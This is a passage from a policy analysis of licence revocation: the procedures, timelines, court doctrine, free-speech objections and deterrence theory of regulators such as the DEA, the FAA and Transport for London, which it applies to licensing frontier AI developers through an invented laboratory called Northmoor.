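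The lawyers then file formal charges, called an accusation, and the doctor has 15 days to contest them. A doctor who does not reply loses by default. Otherwise, an administrative law judge, who works for a state hearings office rather than the courts, hears the evidence and proposes a decision. The board can adopt the proposal, change the penalty, or read the transcript and write its own decision. The doctor can ask the board to reconsider and can then go to court.

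Federal agencies follow much the same sequence. The DEA opens a case by ordering a company or doctor to show cause why it should not revoke their registration, and they have 30 days to request a hearing. An administrative law judge recommends a decision, and the head of the agency, the Administrator, makes it. *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014), from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes these steps.

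### Notice and a chance to comply

Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, a federal agency must usually tell the licensee in writing what conduct is at issue and give it an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance", under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. A licensee that broke a rule by mistake can therefore usually keep its licence by fixing the problem. If Northmoor, the invented AI laboratory, had accidentally failed to monitor its newest model, it could respond by installing the monitoring. The time to respond may be short. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule for explosives licences, gives the licensee 15 days.

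The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. These exceptions are broad. ATF may revoke a gun dealer's licence only for a wilful violation, so the first exception always applies and section 558(c) gives the dealer no right to a warning. Neither exception removes the right to a hearing, which usually comes from the law governing the trade.

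For reactors, that law is the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 189, anyone whose interests may be affected by a proposal to suspend, revoke or amend a licence can request a hearing, and the NRC must hold one. That can include a plant's neighbours as well as its owner, and a case with more parties can take longer. But the NRC can make an urgent order take effect immediately, as it did with the radiography company Mattingly.

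### How long each stage takes

The California figures below come from the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The DEA figures are older and include only averages.

| Regulator and period | Stage | Average days | Median days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California doctors, year to June 2026 | Complaint unit | 162 | 43 | Medical Board of California |
| | Investigation by the board's own staff | 356 | 275 | Medical Board of California |
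| | Investigation by sworn state officers | 549 | 536 | Medical Board of California |
| | Referral to lawyers until charges | 99 | 84 | Medical Board of California |
| | Charges until outcome | 349 | 314 | Medical Board of California |
| | Whole case | 1,131 | 1,142 | Medical Board of California |
| DEA, 2012 | Order until final decision, all cases | 366 | – | Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General |
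| | Immediate suspension until final decision, where a judge made a recommendation | 459 | – | Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General |

The times for the California stages do not add up to the total time because the complaint unit's figures include thousands of complaints that it closes quickly, and because each case goes through only one of the two kinds of investigation.

Investigations go faster when someone else has already established the facts. Sworn officers took an average of 263 days to investigate cases that rested on a criminal conviction, compared with 431 for sexual misconduct and 602 for inappropriate prescribing. An AI regulator would rarely have a conviction to rely on, at least at first.

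California's average for a whole case has fallen from 1,343 days in the year to June 2023, but the improvement may not last. Complaints rose by 24 per cent in the latest year, and the number waiting in the complaint unit rose by 72 per cent. Finished investigations awaiting the board's decision rose from 159 to 297 in one quarter. The averages cover only closed cases, so a growing backlog affects them only later. California is also slower than Wisconsin, where a case that ends in a formal order takes 13 months on average.

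At the DEA, the average time from order to final decision fell from 730 days in 2009 to 366 in 2012. Much of the remaining delay came after the judge had finished. The inspector general looked at 13 immediate suspensions in which the DEA's precedents required revocation, for example because a doctor had already lost the state licence to practise. The judges took an average of 90 days to send these cases on, and the Administrator then took another 203 to decide them. Hearing rights can't explain the Administrator's delay. A legislature could shorten it by setting a deadline for the final decision, without removing any of the licensee's protections.

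More recent DEA cases have taken about as long. The time from order to published decision was 332 days in *Hollywood Medical Rehabilitation Care, Inc.; Decision and Order* (2025), 466 days in *Jody Adams, N.P.; Decision and Order* (2025) and 510 days in *Itani Family Pharmacy, PLC; Decision And Order* (2024). Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but the Hollywood and Itani cases apparently reached the Administrator without a hearing, so even an uncontested case can take a year. Since 2022, DEA's *Default Provisions for Hearing Proceedings Relating to the Revocation, Suspension, or Denial* has allowed the agency to hold a registrant in default for failing to request a hearing or take part in one.

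### How settlement changes the timetable

Most cases never reach a judge's decision. The California Attorney General concluded 2,542 cases for 36 licensing agencies in the year to June 2025. Of these, 55 per cent ended in settlement, 29 per cent in default and 12 per cent in a hearing.

Settling mainly saves the time taken by the hearing, the wait for a decision and any appeal. In the Medical Board's cases, the median settlement reached the board 260 days after charges, compared with 81 days for a default. In contested cases, the lawyers took a median of 66 days to request a hearing date, and the hearing began a median of 191 days after they received a date. Medians can't strictly be added, but these two sum to 257 days, so many doctors seem to settle at about the time their hearing would have started.

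Settlement talks can also delay other cases. DEA staff told the inspector general that judges and lawyers spent time preparing cases that later settled, which left less time for the rest. The agency opened 505 cases from 2008 to 2012 and issued 178 final decisions.

A company can keep its licence for years after a regulator moves to remove it, as the Louisiana drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson did. In May 2018 the DEA ordered the immediate suspension of the company's two registrations, according to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023). A federal court blocked the suspension, and the company kept operating. An administrative law judge recommended revocation in 2019, but the DEA did not publish its decision to revoke until 30 May 2023, more than five years after the suspension order. PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid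 crisis* reported that the agency admitted this was unusually long and partly blamed the company, which had sought postponements during the pandemic and spent a long time pursuing a settlement.

The DEA then set the revocation to take effect 90 days later so that the two sides could negotiate again, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved*. In February 2024 the DEA (2024) announced a settlement in which Morris & Dickson admitted wrongdoing, forfeited $19 million, accepted closer reporting for five years, and gave up one registration but kept the other. A company that can keep operating while its case continues has good reason to prolong it, and Morris & Dickson also ended up with a lighter penalty.

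### Licences that outlive their expiry date

A regulator usually can't avoid a revocation case by letting a licence run out. Under the last sentence of section 558(c), reproduced in FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558*, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency finally decides the application. Without this rule, an agency could close a business by leaving its application unanswered.

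The owner of Indian Point 2 applied for renewal in 2007. This rule let the reactor keep running from September 2013, when its licence was due to expire, until the NRC renewed the licence in 2018.

The rule matters even more for short-term licences. Drug wholesalers must renew their DEA registrations every year, yet Morris & Dickson's case lasted five years. One-year licences for frontier developers would therefore not by themselves let a regulator remove a licence quickly. If Northmoor applied for renewal on time, it could keep training until the regulator reached a final decision.

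### Suspending first and holding the hearing later

In an emergency, a regulator can suspend a licence before any hearing, which is called a summary suspension. The DEA can order one itself if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. California's medical board must ask an administrative law judge for an interim suspension order. Judges granted 30 of these orders in the year to June 2025, or about one for every 5,000 licensed doctors, up from 13 the year before. In Britain, a tribunal separate from the General Medical Council's investigators can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months during an investigation, and only a court can extend the suspension. Involving a judge or tribunal takes longer, but it makes a mistaken suspension less likely.

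American aviation has one of the most detailed emergency procedures. In an ordinary case, a pilot has 20 days to appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, and an appeal puts the order on hold, according to NTSB's *How to file an Appeal*. Under the U.S. Code, the order instead takes effect immediately if the FAA tells the NTSB that there is an emergency and that safety requires it. The case then follows this timetable, set out in eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* and NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*:

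1. The FAA serves the order, and the pilot must hand over the certificate.
2. Within two days, the pilot may ask an NTSB judge to review whether there is really an emergency. The judge rules within five days, without a hearing.
3. Within ten days of the order, the pilot must appeal against the revocation itself.
4. Within 30 days of the appeal, the judge holds a hearing, which typically lasts a day or two, and announces a decision at the end.
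5. Either side can then appeal to the full NTSB, which must decide within 60 days of the pilot's original appeal.

A pilot who appeals an FAA emergency order on the last possible day should have a final decision within 70 days of the order. The same procedure applies when the FAA uses this power against an airline's or manufacturer's certificate.

In 2000, Congress added the review of whether an emergency exists, with support from pilots' unions and airline associations, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. Under the current rules, judges start by assuming the FAA's allegations are true, though they can also consider evidence from the pilot. That assumption makes the emergency finding hard to overturn, but the pilot can still win the case at the hearing.

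The timetable does not limit how long the FAA takes to issue the order. In *Acting unethically?*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) complains that the agency sometimes investigates for months or years and then declares an emergency. AOPA represents pilots, but one of its examples supports the complaint. After a fatal crash in Alaska in August 2014, the FAA revoked the pilot's commercial certificate in March 2015 but did not declare an emergency until that December.

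That pilot then gave up his right to a fast decision, which pilots often do, according to AOPA's *Hurry Up and Wait*. His appeal went into the ordinary queue, and the NTSB did not uphold the revocation until June 2023. His certificates were invalid the whole time, so the delay harmed him without putting passengers at risk. Morris & Dickson, by contrast, could keep selling drugs while it waited.

Many licensees need time to prepare a defence, even when they are already suspended. Between 2008 and 2012, judges made recommendations in 41 cases in which the DEA had ordered an immediate suspension. The registrants had asked for postponements in 28 of them. One case lasted more than four years, and the judge granted 19 extensions. In the 13 cases without such requests, the judges took an average of 105 days to make a recommendation.

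Unlike the NTSB, the DEA had no legal deadline for a final decision after an immediate suspension. In 2012 it took 459 days on average, against a goal of 180 days that it had set itself in 2006. It adopted the goal chiefly because a federal judge had lifted a pharmacy's suspension after finding that the agency had not provided a timely hearing. An agency that suspends a licence and then delays the hearing can therefore lose the suspension before anyone has decided whether the licensee was dangerous.

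## How courts treat revocation

American courts let a regulator suspend a licence before any hearing when the danger is urgent, but a hearing must follow soon. For a large company, a stay of the revocation can matter as much as winning the appeal, because it lets the company keep operating until the case ends. Uber twice appealed against refusals to renew its London licence, and it won both times without ever having to stop operating.

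### When a licence is property

The U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking anyone's property without due process of law. A licence usually counts as property if the regulator may take it away only for particular reasons. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule even to a driving licence, because Massachusetts had suspended it for a cause defined in statute.

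Someone applying for a first licence has a weaker claim than a licence holder, since they have no licence to lose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise lawmakers to state what an AI developer becomes entitled to, and when. They expect due process to be a minor obstacle to licensing AI. Congress could go further and let the regulator withdraw permission for any reason. Developers would then probably have no property right to defend, but a government could close a developer because it disliked the owner.

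A property right does not guarantee that the licensee keeps the licence. It guarantees a fair procedure, and courts decide how much procedure is fair by weighing three factors that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

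*Mathews* concerned disability benefits. The Court ruled that the government could stop paying them without first holding a full hearing.

### The balance in a summary suspension

Northmoor, the invented AI laboratory, had to stop work the same afternoon that its regulator learned someone was copying its model weights. To decide whether the regulator should have held a hearing first, let e be the amount by which an earlier hearing would reduce the chance of a wrongful suspension. Let P be what Northmoor would lose in a wrongful suspension, and H the harm the public should expect if the regulator waits. A hearing should come first if

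e × P > H.

Suppose a three-week suspension would cost Northmoor $200 million, and a hearing beforehand would cut the chance of a mistake from 15 to 5 per cent. The hearing would be worth $20 million. If waiting three weeks means a 10 per cent chance of a theft that does $2 billion of damage, the expected harm from waiting, H, is $200 million, and the regulator should suspend first. If Northmoor had only filed a safety report late, H would be close to zero and the hearing should come first. Judges make much the same comparison without putting numbers on the factors.

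The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) shows that good evidence can make a hearing unnecessary before a licence is revoked. Illinois used official records to revoke the licences of drivers with repeated traffic convictions, and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court allowed this, partly because it got dangerous drivers off the road quickly. The traffic courts had already established the facts, so a hearing beforehand would have caught few mistakes.

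An AI regulator could similarly rely on a developer's own report that someone had stolen its weights. The regulator would have a weaker case if it suspended a developer because its own staff thought a model was deceptive, since experts might disagree about what the tests meant.

### The hearing that must follow

In June 1976, Be Alert, a harness racing horse trained by John Barchi, finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York, and a test found a drug in its urine. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The state still suspended his licence for 15 days, under a rule that presumed the trainer responsible unless he could show otherwise.

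In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York could suspend John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, without first holding a hearing. His horse had tested positive for a drug, and an official's report of the test gave the state probable cause, which was enough for a temporary suspension. But the law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days after it to decide, so Barchi could easily have served his whole suspension before he had a chance to contest it. The Court found the suspension unconstitutional because a suspended licensee must get a hearing that begins and ends "without appreciable delay".

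The Court did not say how many days that allows. The DEA's 459-day average in 2012 seems hard to reconcile with the rule, though many registrants had asked for postponements. Even a month's wait could be costly for a developer that has to stop partway through a training run. An AI regulator with emergency powers would need judges ready to hear these cases at once, as the NTSB has for pilots.

### How a stay can decide the case

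In most American licensing cases, going to court does not by itself put the regulator's order on hold. The licensee has to ask for a stay, and the judge considers four questions, which the Supreme Court restated in *Nken v. Holder* (2009):

1. Has the licensee made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
2. Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
3. Would a stay substantially harm others?
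4. Where does the public interest lie?

The first two matter most. When the government is the opposing party, the last two become one question, because the government represents the public.

Suppose Northmoor's regulator revokes its licence halfway through a six-month training run, and the appeal will take a year. A judge has to decide within weeks whether to stay the revocation, before either side has presented its full case. If the judge grants a stay, Northmoor can finish the model and publish the weights, and the regulator cannot recall them if it wins later. If the judge refuses, Northmoor's staff and customers will start to leave, and it may have too few of either to reopen when it wins. Arthur Andersen won in the Supreme Court too late to recover because its staff and clients had already left.

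A judge could reduce the damage with a partial stay that lets Northmoor serve existing customers but not train or release new models. This would protect most of the company's income while keeping the danger from growing. It would work less well if the danger came from a model already in use.

Stays also determined whether two officials recently removed by President Trump could serve while their cases continued. Lower courts ordered the reinstatement of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, and Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Supreme Court stayed both orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In Wilcox's case, the Court thought the government was likely to win on a central issue. The removals therefore took effect before the Court had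 decided whether they were lawful.

### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses minicab operators, gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012. On 22 September 2017, TfL refused to renew the licence. It said that Uber had misled it about how the company took bookings, had software called Greyball that could be used to evade regulators, and had shown a lack of responsibility on public safety.

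Uber at first disputed these complaints. By the hearing in June 2018, it accepted that the refusal had been justified but argued that it had since changed, according to the High Court's judgment in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2019). TfL no longer opposed a licence. The magistrate granted one for 15 months so that TfL could test the new arrangements.

TfL refused Uber a licence again on 25 November 2019. It had learned that 24 people had fraudulently used other drivers' accounts, some by putting their own photographs on them, to carry passengers on 14,788 trips. In *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), Judge Tanweer Ikram of Westminster Magistrates' Court found that Uber had mishandled the problem but had not tried to hide it. He ruled that the company was now fit to hold a licence "despite their historical failings", and granted one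 for 18 months. Uber had to pay TfL's legal costs of £374,770.

Uber kept operating during the appeal, as Fortune (2020) reported. It did not need a judge's permission because, under the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*, a decision that would make an existing business unlawful does not take effect until the appeal ends. TfL can override this in the interests of public safety when it suspends, varies or revokes a licence, but the exception does not mention a refusal to renew. Because TfL had let Uber's licence run out, it could not enforce its decision immediately.

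The court also decided whether Uber was fit at the time of the hearing, not whether TfL had been right months earlier. The two appeals therefore gave Uber nine and ten months respectively to fix its problems while it kept operating. Between the November refusal and the second hearing, Uber improved how it tested and released software changes. Consultants hired by TfL confirmed that this had closed the main gaps, but TfL's licensing director wanted more time to see whether the changes would last.

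TfL never stopped Uber from operating, but its refusals seem to have had some effect. Uber recorded 55 regulatory breaches in the third quarter of 2018 and four in the second quarter of 2020. Its main programme for reducing breaches began after the first refusal but before the second. The chair of Uber's London board conceded that a critical report commissioned by TfL had speeded up improvements.

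Gouriet and Holland, lawyers for London's taxi drivers, take a harsher view in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*. They stress that Uber committed a series of breaches while holding the licence it won in its first appeal. They have a point, because the first reprieve did not prevent serious new failures. An AI developer that expected the same treatment could wait for the regulator to object and make its improvements during the appeal.

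Uber was also hard to replace, with 45,000 drivers and about three million customers in London. But the judge did not accept this as an excuse for its failings. He reasoned that a business of that scale creates more risk and needs better systems to control it.

### How often regulators win

Figures on court challenges to revocations alone are scarce. In 2011, Richard Pierce, an American law professor, compared studies of court challenges to many kinds of federal agency decisions and found that the agencies won roughly two-thirds of the time. Courts may uphold revocations more or less often than that.

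The chance that a revocation survives, c, also depends on how many licensees go to court. Let a be the share who do, and w the share of those cases that the regulator wins. Then

c = 1 − a × (1 − w).

If one licensee in ten goes to court and the regulator wins two-thirds of the cases, about 97 per cent of revocations stand. A frontier developer would almost certainly sue, so at the same win rate the chance that its revocation would stand is about 67 per cent. That weakens the threat of revocation by a third, but a regulator's reluctance to revoke can weaken it far more. These figures leave out the time a developer gains if the court stays the revocation during the case, which it may do even if the developer eventually loses.

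Gun dealers have an unusually favourable right of appeal. A federal judge can consider the revocation afresh, hear new evidence and give no weight to ATF's view. Dealers can still lose over minor misconduct. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Federal judge blasts ATF for its 'heavy-handed exercise of revocations'* describes a 2024 case in which a part-time dealer had sold two guns to his stepdaughter. The judge saw no sign that this had endangered the public, but upheld the revocation because Congress had left the choice of penalty to ATF. Chambered Group, the Phoenix dealer, also lost in court. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the stepdaughter case shows that a court may uphold a revocation even if it is harsh.

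Regulators are more likely to lose over procedure, as New York did in Barchi's case. They can also lose if their evidence is too weak, if they treat similar licensees differently without explaining why, or if Congress never gave them the power they used. Mark and Scher consider this lack of authority a serious risk for AI. Courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency that tried to license AI under an old statute would probably lose. An agency that ranked violations by seriousness in advance, and followed that ranking, would be easier to defend.

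### What the recent Supreme Court rulings change

Four recent rulings have changed how American agencies work, but only some of them affect revocation.

| Ruling | What the Court decided | Effect on revocation |
|---|---|---|
| *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) | The SEC must go before a jury to impose civil penalties for fraud | None directly, though one appeals court has extended its reasoning beyond fines |
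| *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) | Judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to agencies | Applies whenever a case depends on what the statute means |
| *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) | An agency can issue a non-binding penalty order without a jury | None directly, because it concerns fines |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | The President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will | Indirect, through the people who decide |

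In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine people for securities fraud through its own judges, because defendants were entitled to a jury. The Court relied mainly on the nature of the remedy: a fine punishes, and the eighteenth-century courts that imposed such penalties used juries. Revocation has a different history. Until the 1970s, American agencies seldom imposed fines and mostly relied on suspending or revoking licences and ordering companies to stop unlawful conduct.

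A federal judge has since refused to extend *Jarkesy* to industry bans. Michael and David Sztrom sued to stop the SEC from using its own proceedings to seek to bar them for life from working as investment advisers. Judge Christopher Cooper dismissed the suit, holding that *Jarkesy* covers only civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). A lifetime ban is close to a revocation, so the ruling favours licensing agencies, but it is only one trial judge's decision.

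The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 it overturned an FTC order that barred Intuit, a tax software company, for 20 years from advertising its products as free. The order imposed no fine. The court ruled that the FTC's claim closely resembled a traditional fraud claim and therefore belonged in a federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

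By that reasoning, an AI regulator might have to prove its case in court before it could revoke a developer's licence for lying about safety tests. A court would be less likely to require this if the developer had broken a detailed technical rule, such as one on how to store model weights. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished an earlier case about workplace safety rules, which it compared to a building code. Another appeals court used the same comparison to let the FAA fine a company under its rules on shipping hazardous materials. A court would be more likely to require a trial under a law that merely told developers to take "reasonable care", because that phrase comes from ordinary negligence suits.

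A new regulator could have particular trouble in the Fifth Circuit. That court let the OCC hear a case against two bank officers because the government had long overseen national banks. It did not accept the novelty of the federal tobacco scheme as sufficient reason to let an agency hear a case against a vape seller. AI has no regulatory history comparable to banking's. Intuit is based in California but could appeal to the Fifth Circuit because the FTC's statute lets companies appeal where they do business. If Congress copied that rule, an AI developer with customers in Texas could choose the same court. Congress could avoid this by sending all AI licensing appeals to a single court.

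The Supreme Court may soon settle part of this disagreement. In November 2026 it heard a case about whether the Labor Department can collect money from a farm, Sun Valley Orchards, for breaking the rules on temporary foreign workers. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* that the justices seemed divided. The case concerns money, but a broad ruling on which disputes agencies can decide for themselves could also affect revocation.

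**Fines after AT&T.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the procedure eight to one because AT&T could refuse to pay, and the government would then have to prove its case to a jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, by a lawyer whose organisation supported the FCC's side, reads this as a sign that the Court does not want to extend *Jarkesy* much further. That may be too hopeful, since the opinion discusses *Jarkesy* in only one paragraph.

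Congress could have an AI regulator use the FCC's procedure for fines, but that procedure would be a poor model for revocation, because a developer could ignore the revocation until a jury upheld it. The two rulings on fines also make it slower for an agency to collect from a company that resists. An AI regulator could therefore need a trial for a fine, its mildest formal penalty, but not for revocation, its most severe.

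Before *Loper Bright*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what it means. This makes little difference in disputes about facts, such as whether a developer skipped a test, but matters more in disputes about who needs a licence. If Congress required one for "frontier models" without defining the term, a developer could argue that its smaller but highly capable model was exempt, and the judge would not have to accept the regulator's answer. Congress can reduce this risk by expressly authorising the regulator to define the term.

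In *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The reasoning probably covers most similar agencies. On the same day, the Court upheld such protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, as the Congressional Research Service explains. That exception is unlikely to cover an AI commission, which would lack that history.

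After *Slaughter*, licensees keep their right to a hearing and the grounds for revoking a licence stay the same, but the President can now dismiss the people who decide whether to use those grounds. That power can greatly affect how often licences are revoked. ATF already answered to the President, and its revocations rose and fell with the administration. A President could also press an AI commission to revoke the licence of a company he disliked. Congress could still require a supermajority of commissioners to approve each revocation. That would make partisan revocations harder if the commission had members from both parties, but it would also make justified ones less likely.

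### The free-speech objection

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint. A developer could argue that computer code is speech, that language models produce more speech, and that a licence to build or release them is therefore a licence to speak.

Mark and Scher doubt that this argument applies to every part of a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only computers use. That ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software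 is speech. A developer could reply that a language model exists solely to produce language, so its function cannot be separated from its expression. Mark and Scher accept that text people create with a model is probably protected.

A licensing scheme can be lawful even if models are speech, provided it has enough safeguards. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher draw four safeguards from this and later cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A legislature could write all four into an AI law. Promptness would be the hardest to deliver, and Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

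Courts would also treat a rule differently depending on whether it concerns what a model says. A requirement to guard weights against theft does not, so the government would need only an important reason for it. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, so courts might require a compelling reason and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a bioweapons rule could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban certain training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical of the risk that people might lose control of an AI system.

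Requiring approval for individual models is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than revoking a developer's licence, because revocation also stops harmless models that the developer has yet to build. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper because of what it had already printed. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookshop because people were using the premises for prostitution. A developer that lost its licence for leaving its model weights unguarded would be more like the bookshop. If it lost the licence because its model gave dangerous answers, it could compare itself to the newspaper and would have a much better chance of getting the revocation overturned.

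## Whether the threat of revocation changes behaviour

Most research on punishment finds that people respond more to how likely a penalty is than to how severe it is. Revocation is the most severe penalty most regulators have, and one of the least likely to be used against large companies. The threat can still matter as the final step after a series of milder penalties, but only if licensees believe the regulator would actually revoke a licence.

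### How a likely penalty can outweigh a larger one

The threat of any penalty can be analysed in the same way as the threat of revocation. As before, d is the chance that the regulator detects a violation and G is what the developer gains from it. Let q be the chance that the regulator then imposes a particular penalty and that the courts uphold it, and let L be what that penalty costs the developer. The penalty deters the violation if

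d × q × L > G.

In an invented example, a developer is worth $100 billion and its regulator detects 30 per cent of violations. Revocation would cost the developer all $100 billion, but it expects the regulator to revoke in only 1 per cent of detected cases, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $0.3 billion. A suspension would cost it $5 billion, and it expects one in half of detected cases, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $0.75 billion. The milder but likelier penalty is the stronger deterrent here, as with an asset cap on a bank.

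If the developer could gain $1 billion from a violation, neither threat would be enough to deter it alone. Together they have an expected cost of $1.05 billion, slightly more than the gain. The threat of revocation can therefore make the difference even if the regulator almost never revokes a licence, when a more likely penalty accounts for most of the expected cost.

The result depends heavily on the developer's guess about q. If the developer expected revocation in one out of 40 detected cases, revocation would deter it as much as suspension would. The expected cost of revocation would be $30 million at one case in 1,000 and $3 billion at one in ten.

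A legislature can't make up for a low q by making revocation harsher. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on punishing corporations, calls this the "deterrence trap". He imagines a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 per cent chance of being caught. Only a fine of at least $12.5 million would deter it, and the company could not pay that much. Because a company can't lose more than it is worth, deterring it requires a combined chance of detection and punishment of at least G divided by its worth. For the AI developer above, that minimum is 1 per cent, but the chance of detection followed by revocation is only 0.3 per cent.

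The threat of revocation is weaker against a company that is already failing. A developer that expects to go bankrupt unless its next model beats its rivals' has little to lose from revocation and the most to gain from cutting corners.

The formula also treats a company as one person, but the people who break the rules may not be the ones who would lose most from revocation. Coffee describes a middle manager who faces a 50 per cent chance of dismissal for missing a profit target. If breaking the law to meet the target carried a 40 per cent chance of the company being caught, the company would think the risk far too high, but the manager might accept it. An engineer who skips a safety test to meet a launch date could be in the same position, although one with a large shareholding would have more reason to protect the company. Coffee recommends pursuing both the individual and the firm. An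 AI law could do this by licensing the people in charge of security as well as the developer.

The formula may understate the threat to a cautious executive, who might give up a large profit to avoid even a tiny chance of losing the company. But Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businessmen took bigger risks in small groups than they did alone. If that is true of the people who run AI companies, a small chance of ruin may worry them less than the formula implies.

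### When a licensee should believe the threat

By the time a regulator decides whether to revoke a licence, the violation has already happened. A regulator that cares about the public will ask whether revocation would prevent enough future harm to justify closing the company and fighting it in court, and whether a milder penalty would do better.

Suppose Northmoor, the invented AI laboratory, fails a security inspection. If the regulator does nothing, the expected harm from theft of its model weights is $4 billion.

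| Measure | Harm prevented | Cost of closure and litigation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension until Northmoor passes | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Revocation | $4 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

Revocation would be better than doing nothing, but suspension would be better still. Northmoor can work this out before it neglects its security, so it will expect a suspension even if the regulator threatens revocation.

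Suppose the regulator has already suspended Northmoor twice, and its security has lapsed again each time. A third suspension might prevent only $0.6 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $0.1 billion. Revocation is then the best choice, and Northmoor should expect it. So a threat to revoke can be credible for repeated violations even when it isn't for a first one. But if Northmoor's customers could not switch to another provider and closure cost $9 billion, revocation would do more harm than good even after the third failure. Northmoor therefore has an extra reason to sign up customers who would find it hard to leave.

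Real regulators also face pressure from communities, industry and politicians when they impose penalties (Shimshack and Ward 2019). Coffee gives an example from 1979, in which the FTC had obtained an injunction to prevent a particular outcome in an antitrust case but accepted that outcome after a plant closed and 1,500 workers lost their jobs.

Revoking one licence may frighten other licensees into behaving better, which could make revocation worthwhile even when it does more harm than good in that case. But this benefit comes slowly, perhaps after the regulator's current leaders have left, while customers of the company it shut down will complain immediately.

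A legislature could try to remove the regulator's choice by making revocation compulsory for certain violations, but officials often find ways around penalties they consider too harsh. Coffee reports that between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum fine for a company in an antitrust case was $50,000 per count, the Justice Department asked for the maximum in less than a third of the cases it won. The 1992 law on bank charters seems to have had a similar effect, because the compulsory hearing gave prosecutors and banks a reason to agree on a different charge. ATF's 2021 policy, which allowed exceptions, did raise the number of revocations, but only until the next administration repealed it.

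### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how to combine mild and severe penalties comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, whose *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator uses persuasion, at the base, most often. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. If the company still does not comply, the regulator suspends its licence and finally revokes it. A company that starts to cooperate can expect the regulator to become lenient again.

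Severe penalties are supposed to make the milder ones work. Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and the fine for skipping it is $10 million. A developer would rather pay the fine, unless still refusing to run the test would lead to a suspension that costs it $5 billion. The suspension works only if the developer would lose its licence for ignoring it. If the developer believes the regulator would revoke its licence, it should run the test at the first warning, and the regulator will hardly ever need to go further.

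A regulator that can only revoke licences is weak. Braithwaite notes that many agencies have no effective power except to withdraw or suspend a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that it is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. A company that has committed an ordinary offence can therefore ignore the agency's demands. An AI law that gave its regulator only the power to revoke would create the same problem.

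Braithwaite also suggests that a more severe final penalty makes persuasion work better. The idea came partly from a survey of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers that they rarely or never used. He calls these agencies "Benign Big Guns". The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down a station by revoking its licence, but an observer described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

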